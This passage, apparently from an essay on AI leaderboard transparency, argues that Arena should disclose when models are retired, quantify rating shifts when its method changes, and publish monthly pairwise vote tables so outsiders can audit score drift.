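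Leaderboards should publish the date each model stops appearing in battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had retired some models without announcing it. When the rating method changes, the operator should fit the same votes with the old and new methods and report the shift in points. A changelog entry such as "scores may shift slightly" doesn't give readers enough information to correct an older score.

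Arena already publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use the code and data to test the method, but they can't reproduce the current scores or check for drift in periods the data don't cover.

A monthly table would fill most of this gap without revealing anyone's prompts. For every pair of models, it would count each model's wins, ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so each month's table would fit in a small file. It wouldn't contain enough information to reproduce Arena's adjustments for style, but anyone could use it to fit ratings for two periods separately and compare the anchors.
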